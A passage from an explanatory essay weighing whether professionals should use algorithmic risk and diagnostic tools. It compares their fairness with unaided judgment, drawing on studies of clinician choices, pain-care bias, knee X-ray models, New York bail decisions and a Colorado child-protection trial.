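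Knowing about a bias may also make professionals too confident. Another interviewee said that people automatically correct for a bias they know about. That is difficult to do for an individual patient, because a doctor who learns that a tool misses twice as many ill people in one group still doesn't know which of her patients it has missed.

### What professionals say they would choose

The most direct evidence on whether fairer tools appeal to professionals comes from a discrete choice experiment, a method like the conjoint analysis that Bankuoru Egala and Liang used. In *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, Hendrix (2020) asked 91 American primary care providers to choose between imaginary AI products for reading mammograms. They could also choose a radiologist working alone.

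One feature was the share of patients whom the training data represented well. The more diverse the data, the more willing the providers were to recommend the product. The table shows how much each feature mattered. Each figure, calculated from Hendrix's estimates, is the difference in appeal between a feature's best and worst versions, divided by the sum of these differences for all six features.

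| Feature | Worst to best version | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 15% to 6% | 28% |
| Women without cancer who get a false alarm | 15% to 6% | 18% |
| Who can understand the decisions | Nobody to clinicians | 16% |
| Supporting evidence | Observational data to a randomised trial | 13% |
| Images a radiologist reviews | None to all | 12% |
| Patients well represented in the data | 50% to 100% | 12% |

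On average, diverse data therefore mattered less than half as much to providers as missing fewer cancers. But for one group, about 31% of the sample, all six features mattered to a similar degree, and diverse data mattered slightly more than the others.

These shares depend on the versions that Hendrix offered. If the best product had still missed 14% of cancers, accuracy would have seemed less important. A provider might also want diverse data because they make a product more accurate for her own patients, not because she worries about unfairness. Most participants joined through other participants' recommendations, and Hendrix warns that the results cannot predict how many providers would adopt such a product.

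*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, found 28 experiments of this kind. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 settings they covered. Only seven of the experiments included a feature that the reviewers classed as fairness, and it never ranked first or last. The participants in six of those seven were patients or members of the public. The other was Hendrix's experiment, so the review adds no further evidence about how much professionals value fairness.

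What patients want may still affect which tools hospitals buy. Monash University's *AI and breast screening* reports that Australian women cared most about accuracy, but also wanted clear accountability for errors and did not want that responsibility to fall on AI developers alone.

Xu and Babaian asked more directly about unfairness in their survey of 19 employees of a Boston-area hospital who were taking a course in health-care analytics. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They tended to agree that they would avoid an algorithm with unfair results (average 4.0), and agreed less strongly about one with biased results (3.3). But they leaned towards using such an algorithm if it performed well (3.4). They mostly opposed excluding traits such as race and sex from algorithms (2.4), so a supplier that advertised this as a fairness measure might not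 impress them.

With so few people from one hospital, small differences between these averages mean little. Like the choice experiments, the survey measured only what people said they would do. A hospital group could test actual use by giving all its clinics the same tool and giving a random half of them the results of a fairness check. It could then record how often staff opened the tool and how often they changed a decision because of it.

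### Correcting the score and helping to design it

The child-protection screeners wanted to be able to correct a score when they knew something was wrong with it. Kawakami and colleagues showed them sketches of possible changes to the software. One would let a screener remove a fact or a person from the calculation and see how the score changed. All eight people who saw this idea expected it to help. Opinion was more divided on showing the score's uncertainty and on showing similar past cases.

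The screeners objected, partly out of concern for fairness, that the score counted dead relatives and others who had no part in the child's life. One supervisor gave the example of a father who had been in jail 10 years earlier and was now "a productive citizen".

Letting screeners change the inputs could also create bias if they excused some families more readily than others. Two screeners initially worried about making biased changes or not knowing enough to change the inputs. Staff suggested that the software show supervisors both the original and the adjusted score, and that screeners explain every change in writing. A county could use those records to check whether screeners made more allowances for some groups. But the screeners saw only sketches of the feature, so their approval doesn't show that they would use it or use it fairly.

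For some social workers, no technical remedy would be enough. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed 13 people in British social work in early 2023, including frontline staff, policy specialists and academics. None of them wanted AI to support high-stakes decisions. Several argued that software misses the context of a family's life. Some argued that only humans should make such decisions, an objection that a better training target or a fairness audit would not answer.

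All 13 had bad experiences with earlier technology, which managers had promised would save time. One had been consulted about a new system but saw little of the advice in the final product. They were more interested in software that would find local services or sort incoming enquiries, as long as social workers helped design it from the start. They also suggested training in AI, agreement on what a project is for, and payment for the time staff and families spend on it.

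Wassall and colleagues recommend involving practitioners in design and regaining their trust, but they did not test whether this increases use. Most of the frontline social workers they interviewed had little experience of AI, and people willing to discuss it for an hour may have stronger views than their colleagues. Consultation alone may also not win people over. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council changed Smart Check's inputs but still opposed the project, because its main objection was to using an algorithm on welfare applicants at all.

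## Is it fairer to decide without the tool?

A professional who decides a patient's or defendant's case without a biased aid may still be biased. The useful comparison is therefore between professionals' decisions with the aid and their decisions without it, and an audit of the aid alone measures neither.

Suppose doctors at a hospital see 100 ill patients from each of two groups, and the hospital is considering two diagnostic aids. The table shows how many of these patients the doctors would fail to diagnose. All the figures are invented.

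| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Doctors with the first aid | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Doctors with the second aid | 5 | 35 | 40 |

With the first aid, doctors miss 2.5 times as many ill people in group B as in group A, up from twice as many without it. Yet if the hospital refused this aid as unfair, its doctors would miss ten more ill people in group B. The second aid also reduces the total number of ill people missed, but it harms group B, and a hospital that checked only overall accuracy would not notice.

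### Pain care without software

Pain care shows how biased unaided decisions can be. No test measures pain, so clinicians judge it from what patients say and how they behave. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) reports that half of the white American medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) surveyed endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40% of first- and second-year students believed that Black people have thicker skin.

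The trainees also assessed a Black and a White patient in invented cases. Those who held false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the White patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient. The others rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment. The researchers judged accuracy against the answers of ten experienced physicians, most of whom recommended a narcotic for both patients, according to the University of Virginia. The study does not prove that the beliefs caused the difference, because trainees who hold them may also differ from the rest in other ways.

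In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found that Americans, including nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain than White people. In their last two experiments, they traced this assumption to perceived status and hardship, so clinicians might also underrate the pain of poor patients of any race.

Evidence from hospital records is less consistent. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* examined 13,058 hospital stays. After statistical adjustment, White patients received an average daily dose equivalent to 128 milligrams of morphine, compared with 83 for Black, 79 for Latino and 67 for Asian patients. Before adjustment, Black patients received more than White patients (81 against 58 milligrams). The Black–White gap therefore depends on how well the adjustment accounts for patients' different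 needs, and a higher dose is not always better care.

*Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures* (Jehle, Paul and colleagues, 2024) examined early pain relief in emergency departments at 57 American health-care organisations and concluded that the gap between Black and White patients had closed. Clinicians may have improved, or a fracture may leave less room for doubt than other causes of pain. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. A hospital that wants to know how fairly its doctors make a particular decision without the tool has to measure fairness for that decision.

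### Knee pain that standard grades miss

Sometimes the bias comes from the professional standard itself. Doctors grade knee arthritis on X-rays with a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much more pain than other patients with the same grade, so their pain can seem to come from stress or something else outside the knee.

In 2021 American researchers tested this explanation. They trained a model on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain the patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

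Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same standard grade, but fell to 6.1 among patients with the same model score. Much of the unexplained pain therefore came with visible signs in the knee that the standard grade did not capture.

A model trained to copy radiologists' grades would have repeated the omission. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A model trained without Black patients accounted for only about half as much of the racial gap as models trained on diverse groups of the same size.

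Doctors tend to offer knee replacements to patients who have both severe pain and severe damage on an X-ray. Among Black patients, 11% of knees met both conditions by the standard grade, compared with 22% by the model's score. But the model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used. This was also a simulation, so only a trial could show whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

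### Bail decisions in New York

Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial partly by predicting who will miss a hearing. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared the judges' decisions with a model's. In one simulation, using the model would have reduced missed hearings by up to about 25% with the same share of defendants jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to about 42% with no increase in missed hearings. The researchers found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

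Kleinberg and colleagues, like Angelova and colleagues in their bail study, could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Both teams got around part of this problem by using differences between lenient and strict judges. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a hearing, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss one. The researchers then use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. If seven of those ten missed a hearing, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, so the model has done better than the strict judge. Every outcome in the comparison is known because it uses only defendants who were released.

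This method can test which additional defendants to jail, but not which defendants to release if even lenient judges detain them. To estimate how many fewer people a court could jail, the researchers had to make assumptions about those people based on released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed signs of risk that the records left out, the estimate is too optimistic.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used a more lenient test of judges' decisions. They asked whether any private information, combined with a consistent view of the harm from each kind of mistake, could justify a judge's decisions. They found no such justification for at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges. These judges treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike.

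The test allowed for leniency based on factors such as a defendant's race or age, or the seriousness of the charge. But it could wrongly count leniency for another reason, such as sympathy for parents, as a mistake. The data also end in 2013, before New York changed its bail law. And like the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the study tested what would happen if a formula replaced the judge. In practice, judges can override an aid, and the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues mostly became less accurate when they did.

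### Children's injuries in Colorado

The best evidence on professionals who keep the final decision comes from child protection. *Better Together*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. For a random half of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care.

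Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but not how to combine them, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

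The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate when they had the score, although they did not investigate more children, or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Siblings, custody and recent changes also came up more often in the meeting notes. One explanation is that the score summarised a family's history and left the team more time to consider the new report.

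The results for fairness are less certain. The gaps in harm between other children and those who were Black, Hispanic, female or low-income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but this was due to a software error.

Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child at similar risk, but with the score, the rates were similar. The trial included only about 170 Black children, however, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The researchers found no sign that the low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, but with so few children, they could easily have missed an increase.

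Following the score automatically would probably have been less fair. Grimon and Mills estimate that it would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out, without reducing harm any further. This fits the results from Allegheny County, where screeners' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the score alone.

A similar score in Douglas County, also in Colorado, changed only two of the decisions that Eiermann and colleagues studied. The related trial there was too small to measure effects on children's health. One successful trial therefore does not guarantee that a similar tool will help elsewhere.

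### Repeated errors and borrowed authority

There are also serious arguments for refusing these tools, and some apply even when a tool is more accurate than the average professional.

A doctor who underrates Black patients' pain harms her own patients, and a colleague may notice that she prescribes differently. Young and Matthews warn that a language model could carry the same bias into every consultation, without the differences between clinicians that make one clinician's bias noticeable. A patient who asks for a second opinion may be assessed with the same software. Errors can also last a long time, as they did in the Dutch probation score OXREC.

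Defenders of the tools can reply that a single program is easier to test and correct than thousands of people. Inspectors ran 2.9 million combinations of answers through OXREC, which nobody could do with a probation officer. Human errors can also be widespread. If half of all trainees share a false belief, a second opinion may repeat the error in the first. But the program's advantage is lost if nobody tests it or if the supplier ignores the results.

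A score can also make unjust records seem authoritative. *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race* (Hogan, Davidge and Corabian, 2021) cites a review of many studies which found that police were more likely to arrest minority suspects even when the offence, evidence, witnesses and suspect's record were comparable. A model trained on those arrests turns the difference into a number that looks neutral. The number can then shield the person who relies on it from blame, as Albright argues about Kentucky's bail recommendations.

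Refusing the score does not correct the records. A judge without software reads the same list of arrests and may count them more heavily than a model would. She can also ask about a doubtful arrest and disregard it, which a fixed formula cannot do. Any benefit to the defendant depends on judges doing this. Hogan and colleagues, who use risk tools themselves, conclude that tested, structured tools consistently outperform unstructured judgment. They recommend using tools based on meaningful risk factors, such as an expressed intention to commit violence, and requiring stronger evidence when the consequences are more serious.

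### People who cannot answer back

If a judge tells a defendant she doubts that he has anywhere to live, he can respond by bringing a tenancy agreement. It is much harder for him to challenge a score when the way it was calculated is secret. Hogan and colleagues add that an assessor who does not understand how a tool reached its result cannot explain it to the person being assessed, who then cannot give informed consent.

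The Colorado tool illustrates the problem, despite its encouraging results. The designers published the full list of facts that the model could draw on, but they agreed with the county not to disclose which ones the model uses. Families whom the county decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so they cannot correct a mistake in the data behind the score.

Human judgment can be just as hard to contest as a tool's score. A doctor who believes that Black patients feel less pain will probably not write that in the notes, and may not realise that it affects her prescriptions. Among tools, secret ones are the hardest to contest. With a published points system such as the Public Safety Assessment, a defence lawyer can check the sum and correct a wrong conviction date, but she cannot easily argue that the formula does not suit her client.

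### When the intervention does the harm

The most far-reaching objection is that a more accurate prediction does not justify a harmful response. Hogan and colleagues report that longer periods in an institution can increase reoffending, and that low-risk people tend to get worse when placed among high-risk offenders. Identifying dangerous people has little effect on crime unless they receive treatment that suits them. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, for example if police confront an agitated man because software flagged him and the confrontation provokes violence.

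Some people answer this question on principle. Julia Dressel, who co-wrote a well-known study of COMPAS, told Yale Scientific that decisions before trial should not depend on a person's risk, because nobody should lose their liberty without a fair trial. She praised New York's bail reform, which took effect in January 2020. The magazine described the original law as letting people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail, whatever their predicted risk.

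According to one forecast, New York's reform would reduce the number of people held before trial by 43%, without needing a risk score. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a reduction in jailing about as large using their model. The comparison is rough, because the simulation also kept missed hearings from rising, which the forecast did not guarantee. But it shows that changing the rule can sometimes do as much for defendants as improving the prediction.

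This objection is weaker when a high score leads to help, such as a reminder about a court date. Professionals who refuse the software also still make predictions. Hogan and colleagues recall a group of American patients whom professionals, without any software, had detained as dangerous. After a 1966 Supreme Court decision, the patients moved out of secure facilities and few went on to commit violence, which showed that the professionals had overestimated the danger.

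### When declining a tool protects people

Declining a tool protects people most clearly when the harmful practice it supports also ends. A court that stops jailing people on minor charges no longer has to predict which of them will miss a hearing. If the court stops using its risk score but jails as many people as before, it has only changed how it chooses them, and the defendants may be worse off.

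Refusal is also reasonable when a mistake would be grave and nobody has tested the tool on the people concerned, as with the Indigenous prisoners in Canada. The professional then needs another sound way to decide, which may be a structured questionnaire or a fuller medical examination but not a hurried guess.

When an institution rejects a tool that directs help to people whom professionals overlook, those people are likely to be worse off. If the estimate from Colorado is right, hiding the score from the teams would lead to about three more hospital visits for injuries per 100 reported children. *Better Together* notes that concern about bias has led some American states to hold back from using such tools, and cites Oregon, which dropped its own in 2022. Whether Oregon's decision protected families depends on how its screeners decide without the tool, which an audit of the tool could not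 establish.

Refusing to use a tool sometimes helps one group at another's expense. In the Virginia simulations, judges who strictly followed the sentencing tool would have jailed fewer people overall but given young people longer sentences. A court in that position has to decide whose interests matter more, which it can't do by testing the tool's accuracy.

An office that does not know which situation it is in can run a randomised trial like the one in Colorado. If that seems too dangerous, it can calculate the scores without showing them to anyone and compare them with later outcomes. This silent test could expose a badly wrong score before anyone acted on it, but it would not show how staff would react to the scores.
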